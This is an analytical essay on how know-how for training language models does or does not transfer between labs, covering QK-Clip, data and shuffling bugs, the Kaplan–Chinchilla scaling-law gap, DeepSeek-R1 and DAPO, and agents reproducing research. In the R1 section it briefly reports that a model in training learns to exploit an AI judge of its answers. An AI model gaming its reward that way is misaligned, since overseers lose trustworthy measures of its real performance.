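Moonshot set τ to 100. If a score S reaches 400, τ/S is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the software halves both the query and key weights. Because the score multiplies queries by keys, it falls to a quarter, or 100. The engineers applied this only where scores were too high, so most of the model was unaffected.

K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest scores stayed at the limit at first, then fell on their own after about 30 per cent of the run. Another team can copy the rule that sets this limit even if it doesn't know how to recognise an approaching spike.

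QK-Clip may not be enough to keep training stable in every setting. *Musec* (2026) tested Muon with QK-Clip on small models, suddenly raising the learning rate by 52 per cent and doubling the batch size during training. QK-Clip improved on plain Muon, but the loss still fluctuated noticeably. *Musec* proposes a competing method and its test models were tiny, so its results are weak evidence about a model of K2's size. They do suggest that a team should retest QK-Clip before using it with very different settings.

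Marin's engineers also point out that Meta seems to have trained Llama 3 without QK-Norm. Meta saw few loss spikes in its largest model and never had to intervene to correct a diverging loss. It published many of the settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.00008 and batches that grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens. But a reader cannot tell which setting kept the run stable, or whether it would work in another model, though someone who had watched Meta's failed tests might know.

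### What the records leave out

Hugging Face complains that research reports show only what worked, with some "rosy retrospection". The reports are especially vague about how teams judged the quality of training text. In its overview of K2's data, Moonshot mentions "rigorous correctness and quality validation" but does not describe the checks, and it refers readers to an earlier report for most of the processing. During the Llama 3 run, Meta used less of some texts that it had "later identified as being lower quality", but its account of the change does not explain how it identified them.

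Hugging Face gives more of its reasoning. A published study had recommended that a quarter of the training text be computer code, but when the engineers tried this, the model's English scores fell. With 10 per cent code, the English scores were no better than with none, but the engineers kept that amount because they wanted a model that could program. In earlier projects they had also tried programs that choose the mixture automatically, and these did no better than careful manual tests. According to Hugging Face, people still adjust the mixture by hand for the best recent models.

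Choosing examples for post-training depended even more on judgement, and Hugging Face says that it takes "some taste". For an earlier model, the engineers used a science-heavy collection that looked excellent on paper. When they chatted with the model, it answered "How are you?" with equations, so they made a new collection of everyday conversations. By chatting informally with SmolLM3, they discovered that their software had deleted all system messages (the instructions that set a model's general behaviour) from the training examples. A report that recommends chatting with the model still cannot list every oddity that an experienced person would notice.

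Marin's records are fuller. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes a plan to share the project's code, data, experiments, settings and training logs. Marin's working log on the loss spikes includes attempts that failed. Even so, shared code can differ from what a team actually ran. Marin's engineers had changed their code to leave out a file of questions from GSM8K, a mathematics test. But the cluster still held an older copy of the data, and the model trained on the test questions in that copy.

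Training on copied test questions usually raises a model's score, but on the standard version of this test the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model it was compared with. The copied questions lacked some calculation marks that the standard version includes, and the model apparently assigned those marks such low probability that it did worse. A team that reran the corrected code would have got clean data and a different model, and might have spent weeks wondering what it had done wrong. Merging labs therefore have good reason to copy the data on the machines as well as the program that is supposed to have produced it.

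Marin found a shuffling problem in the same stage of training. To avoid storing a huge list, its software calculated which piece of text, p, came at position x:

p = (a·x + b) mod N

where N is the number of pieces and "mod" means that the count starts again at zero when it reaches N. With a suitable a, every piece appears exactly once. But if a is 3, the order begins b, b + 3, b + 6, so a batch of 8,192 pieces comes from one stretch of fewer than 25,000 neighbours. Neighbours often come from the same source, and the model may then see too much of one kind of text at a time. The engineers suspected this when the training loss shifted suddenly but the loss on separate test text did not.

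They switched to a better shuffling method, replaced the mathematics data and repeated the whole stage, using another 1.1 trillion tokens. The GSM8K score rose from 55 to 69 per cent. The better shuffling probably helped beyond mathematics, since the model's loss fell on most kinds of test text.

Hugging Face had met its first shuffling fault years earlier, but another one still appeared in SmolLM3. Writing down a lesson helps little if nobody remembers it at the right time, so teaching it or building it into a tool may work better. The slides for *pretraining llms* (2026), Argonne National Laboratory's course on training large models, recommend drawing every batch from a fixed mixture instead of joining data collections end to end. They also recommend a program that does this, so newcomers can use the remedy from the start.

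### Attempts to repeat a run

The best test of a training record is whether an outside team can use it to get the same result. The Allen Institute has made this unusually easy to try. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute released every training stage, checkpoint and piece of data for its newest models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The larger model narrows the gap to a comparable Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba after training on a sixth as many tokens. Alibaba has released that model's weights but not its training data. The institute can evidently get close to a company's results, but the comparison doesn't show how easily another team could reproduce the institute's work.

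Outside teams trying to repeat a model have usually changed something. In *Olmo 7B Replication*, Hall describes Marin's attempt to repeat an earlier OLMo model with the same text, divided into tokens the same way. But Marin used a different method for keeping the numbers inside the model at a standard size, so a difference in the results could come from that change or from missing knowledge. Marin also tried to repeat OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. It concluded in *Selected Experiment Reports* that this design beat a conventional model of similar size. That confirmed the main idea, which is easier than matching the original model's scores.

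Marin's 32-billion-weight model is a better example of what a team can get from another's records, though Marin did not intend it as an exact copy. The engineers took its dimensions from OLMo 2's model of the same size and reused some of OLMo's code and data. That data included the GSM8K questions. On Marin's own tests, the finished model averaged 65.2 per cent against 63.2 for OLMo 2, and did better on 14 of 19 tasks. A capable team can therefore match another's model using public records and a few conversations. Marin's staff already had experience from their 8-billion-weight model, so the case does not show what beginners could do.

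Post-training may be easier to pass on. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher reproduced the main stages, including reinforcement learning, on a single machine within weeks, using a recipe based mainly on SmolLM3's. This is the company's own account, and repeating the stages is easier than matching the original model. Still, the result suggests that a good record can save a researcher a lot of trial and error, at least with a small model.

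Another way to test explicit knowledge is to predict a result before the run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project announced an expected loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them used for each token. The run reportedly finished with a lower loss. If teams can make such forecasts reliably, they will depend less on experienced people's intuition about what will work at a larger scale. However, one success is weak evidence, and this forecast was still somewhat wrong because it was too pessimistic.

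These records are much weaker evidence about the leading labs. SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Marin's models are all small by those labs' standards. Llama 3's training used more than eighty times as many chip-days in 54 days as the whole SmolLM3 run, and Wan and colleagues mention a later xAI cluster of 100,000 chips. Kimi K2 is also larger, but its report and Llama 3's are summaries, without the day-by-day detail of Marin's logs.

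Leading labs may have built more of their know-how into software than public teams have, because they can afford more engineers. They also face problems that a smaller team would have no reason to consider. For example, when Meta's chips all paused to save a checkpoint, the data centre's power use could change suddenly by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the electricity grid.

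## Published results that others could not at first reproduce: scaling laws and DeepSeek-R1

Marin and Hugging Face published so much about their runs that outsiders can see what went wrong and when. Teams that want to copy a result usually have much less information, often only a paper. In the two cases below, capable researchers had the paper but still got different results than the original team did, and someone later found at least part of the reason.

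### Two answers about model size

A lab with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. The computing that a run needs, C, is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small runs, that predicts how the best choice changes as the budget grows. For the best model size it has the form

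N ∝ Cᵃ

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the exponent a at 0.88, or 0.73 after they adjusted for the batch size they used. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at 0.5. Suppose the best model at a small budget has 1 billion weights and trains on 20 billion tokens, and the lab then gets a hundred times as much computing.

| Exponent | Model grows | Text grows | New model |
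|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (DeepMind) | 10 times | 10 times | 10 billion weights, 200 billion tokens |
| 0.73 (OpenAI, adjusted) | 29 times | 3.5 times | 29 billion weights, 69 billion tokens |
| 0.88 (OpenAI, unadjusted) | 58 times | 1.7 times | 58 billion weights, 35 billion tokens |

DeepMind used its own scaling rule to train a model called Chinchilla, which beat larger models trained with a similar amount of computing. OpenAI's law had influenced the size of GPT-3, so Meta repeated the error when it made OPT-175B the same size. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) blame the disagreement between the two laws for a vast amount of inefficient computing.

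From 2022 any lab could avoid the error by following DeepMind's rule, but nobody knew why DeepMind and OpenAI had disagreed. DeepMind suspected the learning rate, which engineers usually lower gradually during a run. OpenAI had not matched this decline to the length of each run.

### Three choices behind the gap

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's answer, then corrected one choice at a time until they reached DeepMind's. This took more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million weights.

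They first corrected the way OpenAI had counted. Kaplan's team had left out the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Without it, the count was about 10 per cent too low for the larger models but about 90 per cent too low for the smallest. Suppose the best model size really grows tenfold when computing grows a hundredfold, which is an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses two-thirds of the smallest model and nothing of the largest, the size seems to grow 30 times and the computing 300 times. The exponent then comes out as

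log 30 / log 300 ≈ 0.60

The second correction concerned warmup, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from almost nothing. OpenAI had used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. Some small models should have finished training before then, so they needed extra text to get past the warmup. This made the best model size for small compute budgets look too small, so the best size seemed to grow more steeply with compute than it should have. Porian and colleagues gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had weights.

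Finally, they chose the batch size, the learning rate and an optimiser setting called β₂ separately for each model size. OpenAI had used batches of about half a million tokens for every size, so the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps.

The table gives the exponent after each correction for two text collections, one similar to OpenAI's and one similar to DeepMind's. The shares of the total shift are calculated from the exponents and rounded.

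| Correction | Text like OpenAI's | Text like DeepMind's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer | 0.699 (48%) | 0.706 (38%) |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 (28%) | 0.602 (31%) |
| Tune settings for each size | 0.518 (25%) | 0.497 (31%) |

Hoffmann's team was wrong to attribute the discrepancy to the learning rate schedule. Matching the decay to each run's length only moved the exponent from about 0.60 to 0.57, and the final runs reproduced DeepMind's result with a constant learning rate. So when two merged labs get different results, either team's explanation of the other's mistake is worth testing before anyone acts on it.

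The exact shares are less certain than the list of causes, because making the corrections in a different order could change the shares. Pearce and Song, working independently, attributed much of the gap to OpenAI's way of counting, combined with the small size of its models. They simulated DeepMind's formula with OpenAI's counting method and range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. But they were trying to explain the adjusted figure of 0.73, so they had a smaller gap to explain, and they did not identify the warmup problem. Both teams found that the decline in the learning rate mattered little.

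OpenAI had not hidden any of this, and Porian and colleagues took the batch size and the warmup from its paper. Kaplan's team had noticed the batch-size problem and tried to correct for it afterwards, which produced the figure of 0.73. One of the team's charts showed that many of the best runs ended during or close to the warmup, but a reader would only have looked for this after starting to suspect the warmup. Like the inductance in the laser builders' circuits, the warmup affected the result without anyone realising that it mattered.

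The explanation came about four and a half years after OpenAI's paper and a little over two years after DeepMind's. Few people were probably looking for it, since DeepMind's paper had already given them a rule that worked. Computing power was not the obstacle, because fitting the law once with a fixed learning-rate schedule took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. If the two labs had merged in 2022, their staff could have run each other's training scripts and swapped one setting at a time, which might have taken weeks.

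### How DeepSeek trained R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The company published the weights and a report on the method, but not the training code. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had developed earlier.

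The model gets a question with a known answer, such as a competition problem in mathematics, and writes 16 attempts. A program gives each correct attempt a reward, r, of 1 and each wrong one 0. (A further reward for the right format is left out here.) The software then compares every attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct attempt gets A ≈ 1.73 and a wrong one gets A ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. A setting called the clip ratio, ε, limits how much a token's probability can change before the model writes new attempts.

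DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit such a judge.

DeepSeek first applied this method to a pretrained model that had seen no prepared examples of reasoning. The result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and then used reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of which were correct reasoning from the partly trained model. It finished with more reinforcement learning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's report also recorded two approaches that failed early in the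 project.

R1 has 671 billion weights, so few outsiders could have repeated its training. But DeepSeek had also used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a public model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, and the resulting model scored 47 on the AIME. A well-equipped team could try to match that score.

### From 30 points to 50

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried GRPO on the same Qwen model, which scored only 30. Their paper, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports that other groups had similar trouble and suggests that the R1 report may have left out critical details. The team then changed the method until the model scored 50, and published their code and 17,000 training questions.

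| Method | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignore answers that were cut off | 36 | 6 |
| + raise the upper clip limit | 38 | 2 |
| + penalise excessive length gradually | 41 | 3 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| + skip questions that are too easy or too hard | 50 | 8 |

The first change dealt with answers that were too long. Software cuts off an answer at a maximum length and by default penalizes it, even though the reasoning up to that point may have been sound. This gave the model misleading feedback. Yu's team left these answers out of the calculation, and training became much steadier.

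The team had also noticed that the model's attempts at a question were becoming nearly identical, which left it little to learn from. The usual clip ratio of 0.2 lets a token's probability rise by a fifth before the limit applies. A token with a probability of 0.9 can therefore rise all the way to 1, but an unusual token with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Yu's team raised the upper limit to 0.28, which let the unusual token reach 0.0128. Ten such increases in a row multiply the probability by about 12 instead of 6. They left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would have pushed some tokens' probabilities to zero.

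The third change was to bring back a length penalty, but a gradual one. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lost nothing, and the penalty then grew linearly to a full point at 20,480 tokens.

The fourth change was to give all tokens the same weight when averaging over them. The version of GRPO that Yu's team started from gave every answer the same weight, however long it was. One token in a 10,000-token answer therefore had a tenth of the influence of one in a 1,000-token answer, so the model was barely discouraged from filling long answers with repetition or gibberish. The change added only a point to the score, but the team found that it made training more stable.

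The last change brought the largest gain. If all 16 attempts at a question are correct, or all 16 are wrong, each attempt's reward equals the group's mean, so A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from the question. As the model improves, it gets more questions right on all 16 attempts, so less of each batch is useful. Yu's team discarded such questions and kept drawing new ones until the batch was full.

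The five gains add up to the full 20 points, but the individual figures are rough. Each depends on the order in which the team made the changes. The 2024 AIME also has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three points. Yu's team averaged the scores from 32 attempts at the whole test, which removes much of the random variation in the model's answers but not the variation between training runs. The gains of one or two points could therefore be due to chance.

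The team also reported needing half as many training steps as DeepSeek. The steps are comparable in size because both teams used 512 answers per step. But Yu's team also generated answers that it threw away, so it saved less than half of the computing.

### The same score by a different route

DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature* in September 2025. The revised text gives many settings, including those for the 32-billion-weight model that Yu's team had tried to match.

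| Setting | DeepSeek's 32B run | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Longest answer | 32,768 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | Small, with a new reference every 400 steps | None |
| AIME 2024 score | 47 | 50 |

These differences are a reason to doubt that DAPO was a successful reproduction, because its team may have reproduced DeepSeek's score without recovering its method. Nine of the twenty points came from better treatment of overlong answers. DeepSeek allowed answers to be 60 per cent longer, so fewer would have been cut off, and the problem may have been less severe for DeepSeek.

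DeepSeek also seems to have solved the clipping problem differently, though both teams had evidently learned that the usual limit was too tight. In its revised text, DeepSeek gives a clip ratio of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, and warns that a lower value can make the model worse while a higher one can make training unstable. With a ratio of 10, the probability of the unusual token in the earlier example could rise from 0.01 to 0.11 instead of 0.0128. DeepSeek lists no clip ratio for the 32-billion-weight run, so it may have used another value there.

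The drift penalty is similar. It discourages the model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself, which hinders training meant to teach it a new way of reasoning. Yu's team removed the penalty, while DeepSeek kept updating the earlier version against which drift was measured. Both teams probably understood the problem and chose different remedies.

A team can also match a score without learning much about reinforcement learning. It can use distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), researchers collected 920 old AIME problems, had R1 answer each one once, and trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model on the answers. The distilled model did better than DAPO's model and two others trained by reinforcement learning alone.

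Hugging Face took this route first in Open-R1, a project it began within days of R1's release to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. By May 2025 it had a distilled model with 7 billion parameters that roughly matched DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. This was useful, but distillation was the easiest part of R1 to reproduce, because anybody could generate answers with the published weights.

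If a merged lab only wants a model that scores 50, the training method hardly matters. It matters more when the lab wants to train a larger model or use reinforcement learning for a new kind of task. DeepSeek's settings had worked on a model with 671 billion weights, whereas Yu's team had shown that its own worked on one with 32 billion. Porian and colleagues recovered more of the method they studied, since they could produce either lab's exponent by changing known settings. An equally strong test of R1 would be to run DeepSeek's disclosed settings on the Qwen model and see whether it scores about 47.

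### Omitted details and the skill of finding them

Yu's team dated its paper 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release. This is only the interval between publications, and the team had probably worked on similar methods before. Still, it is much shorter than the eight months that passed before DeepSeek's version appeared in *Nature*. It is also far shorter than the two years researchers took to explain the scaling-law gap, perhaps because many teams badly wanted to match R1.

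All of the missing details can be put into words. The clip ratio is one number in a settings file, and a programmer could add any of DAPO's changes in a few lines. The scaling-law corrections are just as easy to state. In both cases readers lacked explicit knowledge, though for different reasons. OpenAI had published its warmup and batch size without realising how much they distorted the result. DeepSeek understood how important the clip ratio was by the time it revised its text. The revision credits a named employee with proposing the large value and three with demonstrating its significance. Yu's team could not tell whether DeepSeek had left such details out on purpose.

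In a merger, staff could fix an omission like DeepSeek's on the first day by opening the settings file, but one like OpenAI's would take longer because they could find it only by comparing results.

Finding the details may take more tacit knowledge than using them. Yu's team watched the length and variety of the model's answers, along with the rewards, and had to decide which changes were signs of trouble. They admit that even after careful analysis, a change they expected to help often had some other effect. They published the changes that worked, but not a procedure for finding more. Porian's team had a similar difficulty: although it was looking for overlooked settings, it first kept β₂ at 0.95 and got poor results with small batches until it tried higher values.

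### Open recipes after DAPO

Many early attempts to improve on DeepSeek's smaller models were weaker than they looked. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a retest of several models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion weights. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Some other models did better than the original distilled model on the 2024 AIME but not clearly on the 2025 one. Only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the tests. Two merging labs should probably retest each other's best results before they spend time learning to reproduce them.

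By 2026 the outline of R1's training was common knowledge. Yu's team had complained in 2025 that DeepSeek concealed key details, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the training "technically transparent" and treats it as the standard reference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba describe much the same sequence, in which the model first imitates examples and then undergoes reinforcement learning. Programmers have also built such methods into shared software, and *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) examines how they get from papers into seven open-source training frameworks.

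Small models now reach scores that would have been remarkable in early 2025. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights rises from 24.8 to 69.4 on the 2024 AIME after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. DAPO's model scored only 50 with eight times as many weights. The recipe does not account for all of this difference, because Qwen3 is a newer model and started from a much higher score than DAPO's, which started near zero.

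*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls DAPO's result on the older 32-billion-weight model state of the art among models trained by reinforcement learning. The DAPO model averaged 93.6 per cent on three tests, against 91.4 for a model distilled from R1. The experiment with 920 problems found the opposite, so which approach does better seems to depend on the models and tests. SimpleRL-Zoo, another open recipe for the same Qwen model, averaged only 85.1. Its developers had reused questions chosen for a 7-billion-weight model, which were possibly too easy for the larger one.

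## AI agents asked to rebuild training improvements from written descriptions

The researchers who repaired DeepSeek's recipe had years of experience and could ask friends at other labs, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from the report itself. AI agents make a cleaner test because they have never worked with a method's inventor and have nobody to ask. An agent is a language model that can write code, run it and react to the results. If it rebuilds an improvement from a written description, the description was enough, at least for an agent that had already been trained on a great deal of other text.

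A failure is less informative than a success, because the agent may have had a complete description but lacked the ability to use it. A success can also mislead if the model saw the answer in its training data. Researchers can check for this by disguising the material. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), two agents reran published studies after the researchers removed all identifying details. One of them, Claude Code, had a failure rate of only 1.2 per cent, so it was probably doing the work rather than remembering the results.

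### A chain of speed records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small, 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 as fast as possible on one machine with eight chips. A run is timed until the model's loss on a fixed set of text falls to 3.28. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Every record has a public training script and a summary of the changes.

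Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned these records into 19 tasks. In each, an agent got the script for one record and had to match the next. Sometimes it got no hint. Otherwise it got pseudocode (an outline of the changes in a form close to code), a description in ordinary prose, a short paper, or a combination of these. If the old record took t₀, the next one t₁ and the agent's version t, the agent recovered this share of the speed-up:

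(t₀ − t) / (t₀ − t₁)

If the old record was 10 minutes and the next was 8, an agent that gets down to 9.2 minutes has achieved 0.8 minutes of the 2-minute improvement, or 40 per cent.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 per cent. The table gives each model's average with hints, using the best of the five search methods Zhao and colleagues tried.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
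|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| Prose description | 26% | 10% | 19% | 14% |
| Short paper | 25% | 20% | 24% | 34% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 38% | 28% | 24% | 30% |
| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 31% |

Even with every hint, the best agent recovered less than half of the speed-up, but much of the shortfall was due to the agents' own limitations. o3-mini did worse with pseudocode and prose together than with pseudocode alone, although the longer hint contained everything in the shorter one. R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. A better agent might have got more from the same text, so these scores don't measure how much the text left out. The models may also have seen some of the records in training, which would make the scores too high.

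Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini start each task from its own earlier attempts instead of the real script. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. Starting from the real script, it had recovered about 60 per cent of the second. A lab that rebuilt a partner's methods one after another from descriptions might accumulate errors in the same way, which is a good reason to start from the partner's code.

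These models are now old. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs in a related contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Both agents beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps. But the company, which develops AI models, suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had focused too much on other contestants' public proposals.

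Prime Intellect therefore cut off internet access for a larger experiment, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Agents using 18 models started with a method that took 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. The latest human record was 2,600 steps, 690 fewer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, recovering 564 steps, or 82 per cent of the improvement. GPT-5.5 recovered only 8 per cent. It had done much better in the earlier test, when it could read other people's proposals, but it had also had far more time.

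None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Their successful changes all resembled published ones, which the models had probably read about in training. Almost every model found the same good ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they ran better experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or blamed the idea for a failure caused by their own bug. Stronger models retested borderline results and returned to failed ideas after changing the rest of the recipe. Prime Intellect warns that results varied a lot between runs, and it continued only the promising runs.

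### Rebuilding whole papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to write all the code and repeat the experiments without seeing the original code. With help from the papers' authors, the OpenAI team divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, each concerning the code, whether an experiment had run, or whether its result matched the paper. Another model marked each requirement as met or not, and the agent's score was the weighted share it had met.

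Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, with 21.0 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent, or 24.4 per cent with software that did not let it stop early. With that software, o1 scored 43.4 per cent on a version of the test that graded only the code, so it was much better at writing plausible code than at getting the results.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who held or were working towards doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. The people and the agent had the same papers, so the agent's lower score partly reflects its ability. But both also had a list of clarifications from each paper's original authors, so even prize-quality papers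 were evidently not enough on their own.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference. It grouped the papers by what their authors had released.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
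| No code, but public data | 33 | 15% |

The best success rate was nearly three times as high for papers that released everything as for papers without public code. Papers with public code may be easier to reproduce for other reasons, and the models may have seen that code in training. Still, most successful runs started the experiment with the authors' own program. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper, so an agent that relied on either could go wrong.

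The agents' most common mistake was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of their computing allowance, so a lack of computing power does not explain the failures. People seem to do better from text alone. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 study that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 per cent) without the authors' code, though those were not the papers the agents attempted.

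Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it tested on 93 tasks from several sciences. The agent scored an average of 59 per cent but passed the 90 per cent threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. It did better at building and running models than at validating the results.

Practice on other papers can improve this skill. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) describe a paper as an incomplete summary of the research behind it, so anyone who repeats the work has to infer the missing details. They hid figures in machine-learning papers and used reinforcement learning to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, to recreate them by running experiments. Faraday directs GPT-5.5, which writes the code. On papers from other sciences, which it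 had not trained on, it beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 working alone on 60 per cent of tasks. The gain over Claude averaged a modest 6 per cent, and another AI model marked the work. But the result suggests that some of the skill of filling gaps is general, and that a model can learn it without contact with the original researchers.

### Research questions without a recipe

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the central question of an unpublished paper, without a description of what to do. They used two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data encounters unfamiliar conditions. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on rented chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results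 as if they were conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the staff intervened mainly for logistical problems. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

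The original researchers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and much like their own. The agents then dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later criticised, but mixed them with trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They seem to have lacked a sense of how much evidence is enough, which is close to what the Glasgow physicists had to learn from Checkhov.

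Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

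### Anthropic's figures for its own work

Anthropic's figures are much more favourable, but they are all self-reported. It says that, on an internal task, Claude made training code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In a June 2026 post, *When AI Builds Itself*, it said that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

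The 52-fold speed-up and the two rejected papers are compatible because an agent speeding up code can measure its progress after every change, but it has no equally quick way to tell whether its work on a research question is going well. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal research test runs on ordinary processors, so it is unlikely to include the problems that arise on a large cluster of chips. The share of code that Claude writes is not evidence of who decided what the code should do. Salunkhe and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI describe researchers who leave more of the experiments to agents but still judge which results to trust.

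### Could an agent carry a lab's methods?

Even an agent that can't do original research could help two labs merge, because it could work inside one of them and read not just its papers but all the code, the logs of failed runs and the staff's written discussions. If it also wrote most of the code, its records would contain many decisions that engineers used to keep in their heads. The other team could then question the agent, and copies of it could answer a hundred engineers at once, so experienced staff would have to spend much less time teaching.

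The *RECLAIM* results give this argument some support, since agents did much better when they had the authors' code. But none of these experiments placed an agent inside one team and measured what another team learned from it.

Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, and the computer scientist Simon Thorne are more sceptical. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), they argue that scientists form their judgement mainly by talking to each other in small, closed groups, which language models do not join. New knowledge starts in these conversations, and scientists write down only some of it, often much later. Language models learn from the written part, so they should be least reliable about the newest work.

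Their main example is a paper criticising the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors, which Collins sent to some physicists in the field. One of them said it was professionally done, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they could tell from its style and subject that it came from the fringe. They had learned to notice such signs during their training and in conversation with colleagues.

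Part of this objection would not apply to a lab's own agent, which could read staff e-mails and text messages. Collins and Thorne count these as conversation once people know each other. They also concede that a model could soon sit among a group of experts and learn from their speech, although it would still lack the broader training that physicists get before they specialise. The agent would still miss anything that staff say aloud but nobody records, or that staff have never noticed.

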